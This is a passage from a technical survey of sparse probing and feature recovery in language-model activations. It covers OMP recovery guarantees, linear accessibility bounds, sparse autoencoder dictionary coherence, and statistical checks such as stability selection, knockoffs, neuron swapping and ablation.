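With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, this means Mo's theorem cannot guarantee recovery when more than 23 features are active, however the feature directions are arranged.

### Why recovery can work beyond these limits

The coherence condition allows for the worst case, in which every active feature overlaps a decoy as much as possible and with the same sign. Suppose 30 features with random directions are active, each with strength 1. In the worst case, each would add 0.23 to a decoy's score, for a total of about 7. But random overlaps are typically about 0.044 and have mixed signs, so their sum is usually about $\sqrt{30/512} = 0.24$. The highest-scoring of the 4,066 decoys would reach about 0.9, while the best active feature would score about 1.5, so OMP's first pick would almost certainly be correct.

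Fletcher and Rangan's average-case theorem covers all the rounds. In this problem, their formula for the number of measurements becomes $d = 2k\log(m-k)$, which allows about 30 active features when $d$ is 512. The formula is only a rough guide, but 30 is far more than the two that the coherence bound guarantees for the same random directions.

The theorem assumes that the columns are independent and random, which is more plausible for feature directions than for neurons. But the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences placed related words in similar directions. If a network does the same, "December" will be a strong decoy whenever a passage mentions Christmas but not December.

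### Reading every feature with one linear map

OMP is nonlinear because the features it selects, and so the weights it uses, depend on the input, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights to every input. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how much wider a layer must be for linear probes to work.

Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $x = Wf$. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a readout vector $b_i$ for which $b_i^\top x$ is close to $f_i$. They require the readout error to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every feature and every input with at most $k$ active features, whose strengths lie between $-1$ and $1$.

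For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough. Each feature's own direction can serve as its readout vector. If these directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, the $k$ active features contribute less than $\varepsilon$ of interference in total. Random directions have overlaps this small once $d$ is about $4k^2(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the width must be at least proportional to

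$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The proof uses the matrix $B^\top W$, whose entries show how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Showing that some feature directions must overlap wouldn't be enough, because overlapping directions can still have perfect readouts. For example, a readout for "cat" can be perpendicular to the direction for "happy" even if the directions for "cat" and "happy" aren't perpendicular to each other.

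1. This matrix has rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries must be close to one. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a matrix has a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low.
2. The same is true for any sufficiently large group of features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes.
3. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there must then be many interfering pairs, and some readout must respond to at least $2k$ other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each.
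4. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. An input on which those $k$ features are active produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

A sparse solver such as the Lasso needs a width proportional only to $k \log(m/k)$. Garg and colleagues report that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout doesn't help much, so the near-quadratic width requirement also applies to a probe with a threshold.

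For a million features with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives the two widths as about 920 and 20,000. Both figures are calculated with the unknown constants in the formulas set to one. The lower bound also holds only when $\varepsilon$ is above $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, which is 2.2 in this example and exceeds the strength of any feature. So the figures illustrate how the two requirements grow, but they don't show that a layer with 4,096 dimensions is too narrow for linear probes.

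The quadratic requirement also comes from demanding success on every combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a typical input instead. The readout is again the inner product with each feature's direction. Without noise, Vompa proves that every feature's error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

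$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, not a restricted isometry constant. The width grows in proportion to $k$ because overlaps of random sign partly cancel. With a million features, ten of them active, an error of at most 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound gives about 1,500 dimensions. The worst-case construction would take about 22,000.

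The bound assumes that the feature directions are independent and uniformly random, and that the feature strengths are at most 1 and don't depend on the directions. The probability also covers the random choice of directions, so once a network has fixed its directions, some combinations of features may fail every time they occur. Vompa notes that this could matter for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", where a network can't rely on the words that normally accompany Christmas.

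Thresholding can identify the active features only if the weakest one has a strength above about $2\varepsilon$. If strengths go down to 0.2 instead of 1, $\varepsilon$ must be five times smaller, which requires 25 times the width. But unequal strengths help OMP, as they did in Fletcher and Rangan's simulations. Vompa finds that greedy subtraction suits language model activations in particular, because a few strong features dominate them.

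With 512 neurons, 4,096 features and equal strengths, Vompa's bound guarantees that the linear readout can recover up to four active features at a 1% failure rate. A Gaussian estimate, which closely matched Vompa's simulations when failures were rare, gives five. The average-case formula for OMP gives about 30. The linear readout succeeds only if every active feature scores above every decoy at once, while OMP needs just one active feature to score above every decoy in each round.

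### A test with known features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares linear readouts with a sparse solver on simulated activations, so the correct features are known. Each input has $k$ active features with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix combines them into an activation vector with fewer dimensions than there are features. The sparse solver is FISTA, an iterative algorithm for the Lasso, rather than OMP.

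The main measure is the average correlation between the true and estimated strengths, after matching each estimate to a feature. The researchers also trained a classifier on the estimates to predict whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. That feature appeared only with features from one half of the list during training and with features from the other half in the test, so a classifier that relied on the features accompanying it in training would fail.

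With the true directions and ten active features, FISTA's correlation was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for every number of features from 50 to 10,000. On new combinations it was at least 0.83, and the classifier was about 97% accurate.

FISTA also worked well where the coherence guarantee is weak. In a setting with 100 features, 47 dimensions and ten active features, the Welch bound is 0.107, so the guarantee could cover at most five active features, and typically only one if the directions were random. FISTA still achieved a correlation of about 0.98, even with directions learned from 1,000 training inputs.

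Linear probes did much worse as the number of features grew. With 10,000 features, a probe trained by ridge regression to predict every feature's strength from the activations had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true strengths. It still ranked inputs by the one labelled feature quite well, scoring a random positive example above a random negative one about 93% of the time (an AUC of about 0.93). This resembles the earlier example, in which a readout explained only an eighth of a rare feature's variance but detected the feature almost perfectly. Superposition therefore interferes much more with measuring every feature than with detecting one.

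Some of the collapse may be due to a lack of data. With 5,000 training inputs and 10,000 features, ten active at a time, a typical feature was active on only about five inputs.

The true directions are unknown in a real network, and learning them was the main difficulty. With 5,000 features, SAEs and a classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the directions both learned directions whose cosines with the true ones were only about 0.2 to 0.35. With 10,000 features, the classical method's correlation fell to about 0.3. An SAE that always activated ten latents selected the correct features only 3% of the time.

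To test whether the SAEs' encoders were the problem, the researchers kept each SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most types of SAE, the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while the classical method reached 0.75 to 0.95 when there were few enough features for it to work. These SAEs had learned the wrong directions, so a better solver couldn't recover the right features. The exception was the TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ most active latents. With 100 features, it learned good directions and achieved a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations.

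The gains were small in real language models. Classifiers trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B for eight text datasets had an average accuracy of 95.8% with the classical method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. These datasets don't test new combinations of features, where the simulations showed an advantage over linear probes.

### How coherent are learned directions?

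An SAE's learned directions, its *dictionary*, can serve as the design matrix when the true $W$ is unknown. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained SAEs with 512 dimensions and 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M. The largest overlap in the TopK dictionaries was 0.99, compared with 0.23 for random directions. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B, it rounded to 1.00.

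Coherence therefore gives no guarantee for these dictionaries when two or more latents are active. As with neurons, one pair of near-duplicates is enough to cause this. The 90th percentile of coherence in the Pythia dictionaries was much lower, at about 0.33.

Chaudhry and colleagues also varied coherence directly in simulations, by mixing a shared direction $v$ into each independent random direction $u_j$:

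$$w_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;v$$

A larger $\rho$ makes all the directions more alike. There were 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. Every type of SAE learned reasonably well at $\rho = 0$, but at $\rho = 0.9$ almost 98% of the latents in a TopK SAE never activated. Chaudhry and colleagues' own version, which uses a different sparsity penalty, reduced this to 41%.

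Even with known directions, $\rho = 0.9$ would be difficult for OMP. If every pair of directions overlapped by exactly 0.9, the coefficients in the exact recovery condition would sum to 0.993 for $k = 16$, just below the limit of 1. Small irregularities in the overlaps could therefore violate the condition.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a condition that ignores combinations of latents that never arise. For two random inputs, let $S$ be the set of latents active on at least one of them. A dictionary has the *approximate restricted isometry property* at level $\delta$ if the directions in $S$ satisfy the RIP inequality with that $\delta$ for almost every such $S$, rather than for every set of a given size. The condition uses two inputs because the difference between two competing explanations of an activation is a combination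 of the latents in either one.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on the same data will learn nearly the same directions and strengths if both satisfy this condition, reconstruct the activations well and use a wide enough variety of latent combinations. Sharing the same directions doesn't by itself guarantee that two SAEs activate the same latents. If four directions lie in the same plane, for example, one SAE could reconstruct any point in it from the first two, while the other SAE could use the other two.

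They don't measure $\delta$ itself. They measure $R$, the average squared deviation from one of the eigenvalues of $W_S^\top W_S$, where $W_S$ contains only the directions in $S$. For directions of length one, it equals

$$R = (|S|-1) \times \text{average squared overlap within } S$$

For each input, $S$ contains the 80 latents with the largest scores before the SAE discards all but 40. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about $79/768 = 0.10$.

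The table shows results for Pythia-160M SAEs with 4,096 latents. Nelson and colleagues trained each type of SAE several times and matched the latents from different runs. Agreement is the number of matching latents that two runs both activate on an input, divided by the number that either activates. They calculated agreement for the SAE's own encoder and for OMP applied to the same dictionary. The last column gives the accuracy of sparse probes that predict labelled concepts from the latents.

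| Type of SAE | Average squared deviation | Agreement with OMP | Agreement with own encoder | Sparse probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.909 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| Also penalises overlap | 0.114 | 0.472 | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| Also has a multistep encoder | 0.132 | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.908 |

Penalising overlap between the dictionary's latents brought it close to the level for random directions and made OMP's choices more consistent. Agreement between runs rose from 0.398 to 0.472. For two runs that each select 40 latents, this means sharing about 26 rather than about 23. Even with the best dictionary, about 14 of each run's 40 latents were therefore not selected in the other run.

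These measurements also show that Mo's theorem can't apply at $k = 40$, where it requires $\delta_{41}$ to be below 0.156. By the averaging argument above, an average squared deviation of 0.183 over sets of 80 means that $\delta_{41}$ is at least 0.30. With the overlap penalty, $\delta_{41}$ is at least 0.24, which is still too high. Random directions wouldn't meet the requirement either.

OMP can nevertheless do well at this size. Nelson and colleagues simulated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. OMP's agreement between runs was 0.91 when the SAE allowed negative strengths, and it rose to 0.997 when the multistep encoder learned the directions almost perfectly. The average-case formula allows about 46 active features here, while the coherence-based guarantee covers only two or three.

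The poorer results on Pythia may be partly due to the 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, which OMP has to treat as noise. Wang's worst-case result for 40 active features requires the signal's squared length to be more than 40 times that of the noise, but here it was only about five times as large.

### Dictionaries trained for greedy selection

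Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a greedy method called matching pursuit into the SAE. Their encoder selects the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats, without OMP's refit. If two active features overlap by $\rho$ and have strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the first one selected gets a strength of $\alpha_1 + \rho\alpha_2$, and matching pursuit doesn't go back to correct it. OMP's refit would correct the strengths, but neither method removes a wrongly selected feature.

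Costa and colleagues measured cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one direction and a group of others. It was higher for matching-pursuit SAEs than for standard ones across the whole dictionary, but lower among the latents selected together for an input.

Low overlap among the selected latents isn't enough to meet the exact recovery condition, which also limits how well they can explain each decoy. A dictionary with high overall coherence may contain many strong decoys. The low overlap may also result from the method, because matching pursuit is unlikely to select a latent similar to one whose contribution it has already subtracted, even if the network had activated both features.

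Simulations with known features provide better evidence that this encoder can help. Costa and colleagues arranged 20 concepts in a hierarchy of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. With low or moderate overlap between related concepts, only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them. Two standard types of SAE merged children with their parents, and an SAE designed for hierarchies distorted the relationships between siblings. With high overlap, the matching-pursuit SAE failed too.

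Another approach is to reduce the overlap between the directions, and then adapt the network to them. Miller and colleagues further trained an SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on the squared overlap between its directions. They then fine-tuned the model with the SAE inserted. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty increased, with no significant loss of accuracy on maths problems.

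Reducing overlap also made interventions more precise. When Miller and colleagues replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another, the new name appeared in the output 75% of the time under the strongest penalty, compared with 62% with no penalty.

The SAE activates 20 latents at a time in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound for these sizes is 0.020, which would allow a coherence guarantee for up to 24 active latents. Random directions would allow only about four. A guarantee for 20 would therefore require directions close to the best possible arrangement. Even then, the guarantee would apply to the fine-tuned model, whose features may differ from those of the original.

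### A well-conditioned dictionary can miss the concept

Coherence, restricted isometry constants and the exact recovery condition depend only on the overlaps between directions. Rotating every direction in the same way preserves these overlaps, so the rotated dictionary has the same guarantees even if none of its directions still matches a feature of the network. Random directions are better conditioned than any of the Pythia-160M dictionaries in the table, although they are unrelated to what the model represents.

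A dictionary must also reconstruct the activations, which rules out most arbitrary rotations. But good reconstruction and low overlap don't ensure that any latent matches a labelled concept. In the table, the average squared deviation ranges from 0.114 to 0.183, while sparse probing accuracy stays between 0.906 and 0.909. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

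*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary's size and sparsity can identify the true features. Suppose the true dictionary explains every activation exactly with at most $k$ features, and the inputs include every combination of features. Then any other dictionary that explains every activation exactly and offers an efficient trade-off between size and sparsity must use at least $2k$ features on some input. In practice, dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained, and text doesn't contain every combination of features.

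Even the true features may not include the concept a researcher has labelled. The researcher then has to choose among latents, as in the earlier work on birds and everyday scenes, which is the same problem as choosing among neurons. How well a probe can choose depends on how the latents' activations correlate across inputs, which the overlaps between their directions don't determine. Two latents can have perpendicular directions and still fire on nearly the same inputs, leaving a probe with little basis for choosing between them.

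## What can still be promised, and how can a given probe be checked?

When neurons are correlated and other features interfere, no theorem guarantees that OMP will find the right neurons. Its selection is still guaranteed to achieve at least a certain fraction of the predictive performance of the best set of the same size. To find out whether a particular probe selected the right neurons, a researcher has to test that probe.

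### A guarantee about fit

Greedy selection does worst when several neurons are useful together but nearly useless one at a time. Das and Kempe measure how bad this can get with the *submodularity ratio*. If $R^2_S$ is the share of the label's variance that the neurons in $S$ explain, the ratio is

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,T}\; \frac{\sum_{j \in T}\big(R^2_{L \cup \{j\}} - R^2_L\big)}{R^2_{L \cup T} - R^2_L}$$

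where $L$ is any part of the greedy selection and $T$ is any set of at most $k$ neurons outside $L$. The numerator adds up what the neurons in $T$ would each contribute on their own, and the denominator is what they contribute together. The ratio is at most one, because $T$ can be a single neuron.

For forward regression, which adds whichever neuron most improves the fit, Das and Kempe prove that

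$$R^2_{\text{greedy}} \ge (1 - e^{-\gamma})\, R^2_{\text{best}}$$

where $R^2_{\text{best}}$ is the fit of the best $k$ neurons. The proof tracks the gap between the two. Adding all the neurons in the best set would close the gap, and their separate contributions sum to at least $\gamma$ times its size, so the most useful neuron closes at least $\gamma/k$ of it. After $k$ rounds, at most $(1-\gamma/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is no more than $e^{-\gamma}$.

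The guarantee for OMP is weaker because OMP scores neurons by their correlation with the residual. Das and Kempe multiply the exponent by $\lambda_{2k}$, the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any $2k$ neurons. The general guarantee from Elenberg and colleagues, described earlier, improves this to

$$R^2_{\text{OMP}} \ge (1 - e^{-\lambda_{2k}})\, R^2_{\text{best}}$$

Das and Kempe also prove that $\gamma \ge \lambda_{2k}$, so low correlations between neurons ensure a high submodularity ratio. Because the ratio also depends on the label, it can be high even when some neurons are nearly identical.

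In the earlier example with four features and three neurons, OMP picked $x_3$ and $x_1$, which explain 73% of the variance, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ explain all of it. After $x_3$, which explains 67%, adding $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone gains 6 percentage points, but adding both gains 33. The submodularity ratio is therefore $(6 + 6)/33$, or 0.36, which guarantees forward regression 30% of the best fit. Forward regression picks the same neurons as OMP here. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.16, so OMP's guarantee is 15%, or 6% by the original theorem. OMP's fit was much better than any of these guarantees, but one of the two neurons it picked was wrong.

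Das and Kempe found a similar gap between theory and practice. They selected two to eight variables from datasets with at most 29, few enough to find the best set by exhaustive search. Forward regression was optimal or nearly so, and OMP was only slightly worse. The submodularity ratio was mostly below 0.4 on the real datasets, and a ratio of 0.4 guarantees only about a third of the best fit. The eigenvalues were much smaller, because some variables were almost copies of each other.

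Language models have the same problem. In the Llama-2-7B layers where two neurons have a correlation of 0.8, $\lambda_{2k}$ is at most 0.2, so OMP's guarantee is at most 18%.

Selecting more neurons improves the guarantee. After $r$ rounds, Elenberg and colleagues replace the exponent with $\lambda r/k$, where $\lambda$ now covers sets of $k + r$ neurons. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, OMP needs to select $6k$ neurons to guarantee 95% of the best $k$-neuron fit. A 30-neuron probe that predicts as well as the best five is less useful for identifying which five matter.

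For logistic and other losses, Elenberg and colleagues prove that restricted strong convexity gives a lower bound on the submodularity ratio $\gamma$. They also prove that ranking neurons once and keeping the top $k$ achieves at least a fraction $\gamma/k$ of the best possible improvement, so the guarantee for five neurons is at most 20%.

Computing the submodularity ratio for a large layer is impractical, but a regression on the whole layer gives a simpler bound on what a better search could gain, because no set of $k$ neurons can fit the training data better. If a greedy probe explains 60% of the variance and the full regression explains 75%, the greedy probe explains at least 80% as much variance as the best set of $k$ neurons would. This check requires many more inputs than neurons, since otherwise the full regression fits the labels perfectly.

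### Checking the selection against every other neuron

The true support is unknown, but a researcher can compute the sums from the exact recovery condition for the selected set instead, by regressing each unselected neuron on the selected ones. This is fast because all the regressions share one $k \times k$ matrix inverse.

If the sum is one or more, then for some concepts built exactly from the selected neurons, OMP would pick a different neuron or tie. In the four-feature example, the sum for the omitted neuron $x_2$ is 1.48. In the three-neuron example, where a decoy has a correlation of $c$ with each of two true neurons, the sum for the neuron OMP leaves out is $c/(1-c)$. This exceeds one when $c$ is above 1/2, which is also when OMP selects a wrong neuron.

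When all the sums are below one, OMP would find this set if it were the true support and there were no noise, but the set might still be wrong. Suppose the label is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated. One decoy has a correlation of 0.55 with each of them, a second has a correlation of 0.2 with each, and the decoys are uncorrelated with each other. OMP first picks the first decoy, which scores 1.1. It then picks the second, which scores 0.4, just above the true neurons' 0.395. Both picks are wrong, even though the sum for each true neuron is only 0.75.

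The check also misses identification error. In the earlier dilution example, OMP picks two neurons that carry the concept and one for a related concept. The sum for the third carrier, which OMP leaves out, is only 0.20.

### Planting a known support

A researcher can test OMP on real activations by inventing a concept whose neurons are known. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used the same approach with two genetic datasets. They discarded the real outcomes, chose a few variables at random and generated new outcomes from those variables.

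1. Standardise the activations and choose $k$ neurons at random.
2. Give them random weights and compute the weighted sum for each input.
3. Add independent noise, so that the $k$ neurons explain about as much of the variance as the real probe does.
4. Run OMP for $k$ rounds and count how many of the planted neurons it finds.
5. Repeat at least 100 times, then vary $k$ and the amount of noise.
6. Shuffle each neuron's values across inputs, using a different random order for each neuron, and repeat the whole test with new labels.

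Shuffling preserves the distribution of each neuron's activations but removes the correlations between neurons, except those that arise by chance. Comparing the shuffled and original versions therefore shows how much harm the correlations do.

| Recovery with real activations | Recovery with shuffled activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Correlations are not a serious problem at this $k$ and noise level |
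| Low | High | Correlations between neurons mislead OMP |
| Low | Low | There is too little data or too much noise |

Random supports may be easier to recover than the real one, because the neurons a probe selects may correlate unusually strongly with other neurons. So it is worth planting a label on the selected neurons too, using their fitted weights. If OMP can't recover those neurons from labels that fit the model perfectly, there is little reason to trust its selection on the real labels.

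The test can't show that the real concept has a small support, since every planted concept has one by construction. It also makes recovery look easier than it is, because its noise is independent of the neurons, while real interference from other features is correlated with them. A harder version would replace the noise with a weighted sum of several hundred other neurons. To imitate yes-or-no labels, one can convert each sum to a probability and draw the label at random, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann did in their classification tests.

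### Resampling the inputs

*Stability selection* runs a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the method chooses most often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who introduced it, found that 100 halves were enough and that cutoffs between 60% and 90% of the halves gave similar results. With text, each document should go entirely into one half, so that neighbouring tokens stay together.

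If the method selects $q$ neurons on average per half and the cutoff is $\pi$, the expected number of wrong neurons it keeps is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,d}$$

For five neurons out of 16,384 and a cutoff of 90%, the bound is 0.002. But it assumes the method is equally likely to select any irrelevant neuron. In a layer with superposition, a neuron for a related concept can be much more likely to be selected than other irrelevant neurons. The decoy in the dilution example is twice as correlated with the label as any true neuron, so with a reasonable amount of data OMP would select it in nearly every half.

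*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) proves bounds that don't need this assumption. They limit how many variables stability selection keeps from among those the original method would rarely select, so they don't cover a decoy that OMP selects almost every time. A high selection frequency therefore shows that a choice doesn't depend on the particular sample, but the choice can still be wrong.

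A low selection frequency can also be misleading. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) study data with several near-copies of an important hidden variable. The Lasso tends to select one copy on each half of the data, roughly at random, so each copy has a low frequency. In one simulation with ten copies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable, many copies ranked below variables with weaker effects. OMP should behave similarly, since it also skips near-copies.

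Faletto and Bien's solution is to group the correlated variables and record how often the method selects at least one member of each group. If ten neurons are each selected in only 10% of halves, but at least one of them is selected in every half, the neurons are probably interchangeable. If the groups are also rarely selected, the concept may be spread over many neurons, or its signal may be too weak.

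### Swapping and ablating neurons

Another check is to replace each selected neuron with the unselected neuron most correlated with it, refit the probe, and compare its accuracy on new data with the original probe's. If the accuracy barely changes, it can't be evidence for that particular neuron over its replacement.

If a one-neuron probe's neuron has a correlation of $\rho$ with the concept, and a substitute has a correlation of $s$ with that neuron but no other connection with the concept, then the substitute's correlation with the concept is $\rho s$. This is the baseline for the comparison. With $\rho = s = 0.8$, replacing the neuron with the substitute would lower the explained variance from 64% to 41%. A smaller drop suggests that the substitute has information about the concept that the original neuron lacks.

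Swapping can also reveal search error, because a swap sometimes improves the probe. In the four-feature example, $x_2$ is the closest correlate of $x_3$ outside the selected pair, and replacing $x_3$ with $x_2$ raises the explained variance from 73% to 100%.

A large drop shows that the neuron contributes something its closest correlate doesn't, at least on this dataset. The neuron could still be doing this only by cancelling interference in another neuron.

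The final check is *ablation*, which means fixing the selected neurons at their average activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. To interpret the change, the researcher needs to compare it with the change on inputs without the concept, and with the change from ablating random neurons that are about equally active. If the change is large only for the selected neurons, and only when the concept is present, the model probably uses them for something related to the concept. If it is large on all inputs, the neurons may be polysemantic and the change may have little to do with the concept.

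If ablation has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, since other neurons may carry the same information. One can test for this redundancy by ablating the selected neurons one at a time, then together, then along with the substitutes from the swap test. This can show whether these neurons compensate for each other, but neurons in another layer could still be compensating.

### Reducing search error

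| Remedy | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Forward-backward selection | An early wrong pick that OMP can't undo |
| Exact search | Any better set that greedy selection misses |
| Decorrelating the columns | Decoys that score highly because they correlate with several true neurons |
| Stability selection | Picks that depend on the particular sample |
| Knockoffs | Neurons that add no information about the label |
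| Reporting groups of neurons | Arbitrary choices between near-copies |
| Harder negative examples | Neurons that respond to related concepts |

*Forward-backward selection* is greedy selection with a backward step that can remove earlier picks, as in the algorithm from Jalali and colleagues. Zhang proposed a version in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models*. After a forward step reduces the squared error by $\delta$, this version removes any neuron whose removal would raise the error by no more than $\delta/2$. In the four-feature example, the first three steps add $x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Since $x_3$ then contributes nothing, the algorithm removes it, leaving the right pair. This works only if the probe may temporarily hold more than $k$ neurons.

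Zhang simulated 500 correlated variables, five of which mattered, with 100 observations. Out of five picks, forward-backward selection got an average of 0.76 wrong, compared with 1.8 for forward selection and 3.2 for the Lasso. Zhang's version of forward selection is equivalent to OMP when all the columns have the same length.

Zhang also proves that the algorithm finds the exact support with high probability, without requiring the exact recovery condition. Let $\lambda_s$ be the smallest eigenvalue for any $s$ neurons, where $s$ is large enough that $s\lambda_s^2 \ge 8k$. On standardised neurons, every true weight must be at least

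$$\frac{12.8\,\sigma}{\lambda_s^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\eta)}{n}}$$

and the chance of failure is then at most $3\eta$. With 16,384 neurons, 10,000 inputs and $\eta = 0.01$, the minimum is about $0.5\sigma$ if the neurons are uncorrelated. A single pair with a correlation of 0.8 raises it to at least $12\sigma$, at which point the concept would have to be almost free of noise. The theorem also assumes independent noise, so it doesn't cover interference.

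*Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for General Convex Smooth Functions over A Cardinality Constraint* (Liu, Fujimaki and Ye, 2014) covers versions for other losses, including logistic loss. One version uses gradients to choose each new variable, so it doesn't have to refit a model for every candidate.

Working purely backwards is less reliable. As Zhang points out, a model with more variables than observations can fit the data perfectly, and removing any one variable still leaves a perfect fit, so the fit doesn't show which variables matter. For larger $k$, Gurnee and colleagues used a partly backward method, repeatedly retraining a probe on the neurons with the largest weights and keeping fewer each time. This method can discard an early wrong choice but can't restore a dropped neuron.

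Exact methods, such as the cutting-plane search that Gurnee and colleagues used for small $k$, could in principle eliminate search error. But searching more thoroughly also creates more chances to fit accidental patterns. On house-price data with 50 training observations, Zhang's algorithm always had lower training error than forward selection, but its test error rose faster as the number of variables grew.

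To decorrelate the columns, the researcher multiplies the standardised activations by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix. This produces one new column per neuron, uncorrelated with the others and as close as possible to the original. OMP then selects among the new columns, and the researcher refits the probe on the corresponding neurons. In the three-neuron example, this raises the correlation needed for OMP to select the decoy from 1/2 to 2/3. It also fixes the four-feature example.

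The improvement isn't guaranteed, because each new column is a mixture of neurons, and a concept that depends on $k$ neurons usually depends on more than $k$ mixtures. In the three-neuron example with $c = 0.6$, the decoy's column gets a weight of 0.69, while each true neuron's column gets 0.87. Estimating the correlation matrix also requires many more inputs than there are neurons, and near-duplicate neurons make its inverse unstable.

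### Reducing chance selections

Stability selection is more powerful when the selection method is partly random. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised OMP, each round chooses at random among all neurons whose scores are at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest score.

In the three-neuron example with $c = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the decoy scores 1.2 and each true neuron scores 1, so the first pick is equally likely to be any of the three. If the first pick is a true neuron, the second must be the other true neuron, because the decoy's score drops to 0.6. If the first pick is the decoy, the second is one of the true neurons at random. Over many runs, each true neuron appears 83% of the time and the decoy 33%, whereas ordinary OMP always picks the decoy.

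Meinshausen and Bühlmann report a proof that, given enough data, this method finds the right support even when the sums in the exact recovery condition are well above one, if $\alpha$ is low enough. In their simulations, which included OMP and the Lasso, stability selection found at least as many correct variables as the original method, except when the variables were independent and it made little difference. These results assume a true sparse support and independent noise, so they concern search error and chance rather than identification error.

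*Knockoffs* limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected variables that are wrong. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that works for any relationship between the variables and the label. For neurons, the method works as follows.

1. Create an artificial copy of each neuron, its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any neuron with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
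2. Fit one probe on all the neurons and knockoffs together.
3. Let $g_j$ be the absolute weight of neuron $j$ minus that of its knockoff. If a neuron adds no information, $g_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : g_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : g_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target rate, and select the neurons with $g_j \ge t$.

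The number of neurons that lose to their knockoffs by at least $t$ estimates how many uninformative neurons win by at least that much. The false discovery rate is estimated by adding 1 to this count and dividing by the number of neurons selected, so a target of 10% requires selecting at least ten neurons or none. A five-neuron probe would need a target of at least 20%.

The method requires the joint distribution of the neurons. Researchers can estimate it from as much unlabelled text as they like, although a layer's activations may be hard to model. Near-duplicate neurons are also a problem. In a common way of constructing knockoffs, a single pair of standardised neurons with a correlation of 0.99 means that every neuron has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff, so few neurons can score much higher than their knockoffs.

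Candès and colleagues define the right variables as the smallest set that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the label. This set includes neurons that only cancel interference. In the earlier example with one neuron for $f_1 + f_2$ and another for $f_2$, both count as right for $f_1$. If a concept is spread over a whole layer, every neuron in the layer may count.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled sentences to find latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive. Among the 512 latents with the highest average activation, the method selected 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. But the knockoffs were built on the assumption that the latents were jointly Gaussian, and one of the three highest-scoring latents was active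 on only 5% of inputs, so the true rate could be above 10%. A method that limits false selections can also miss informative latents, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal.

### Reducing identification error

When several neurons are interchangeable, a researcher can report the whole group instead of the one OMP selected. Faletto and Bien also replace each group with an average of its members, weighted by how often the method selects each one. In their tests, this average predicted better than a single member because averaging reduces the noise in the individual copies. For a sparse probe, reporting the group identifies more accurately which neurons carry a concept, although strongly correlated neurons may carry different features.

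To identify neurons that only cancel interference, the researcher can convert the probe's decoding weights to encoding weights, as described earlier.

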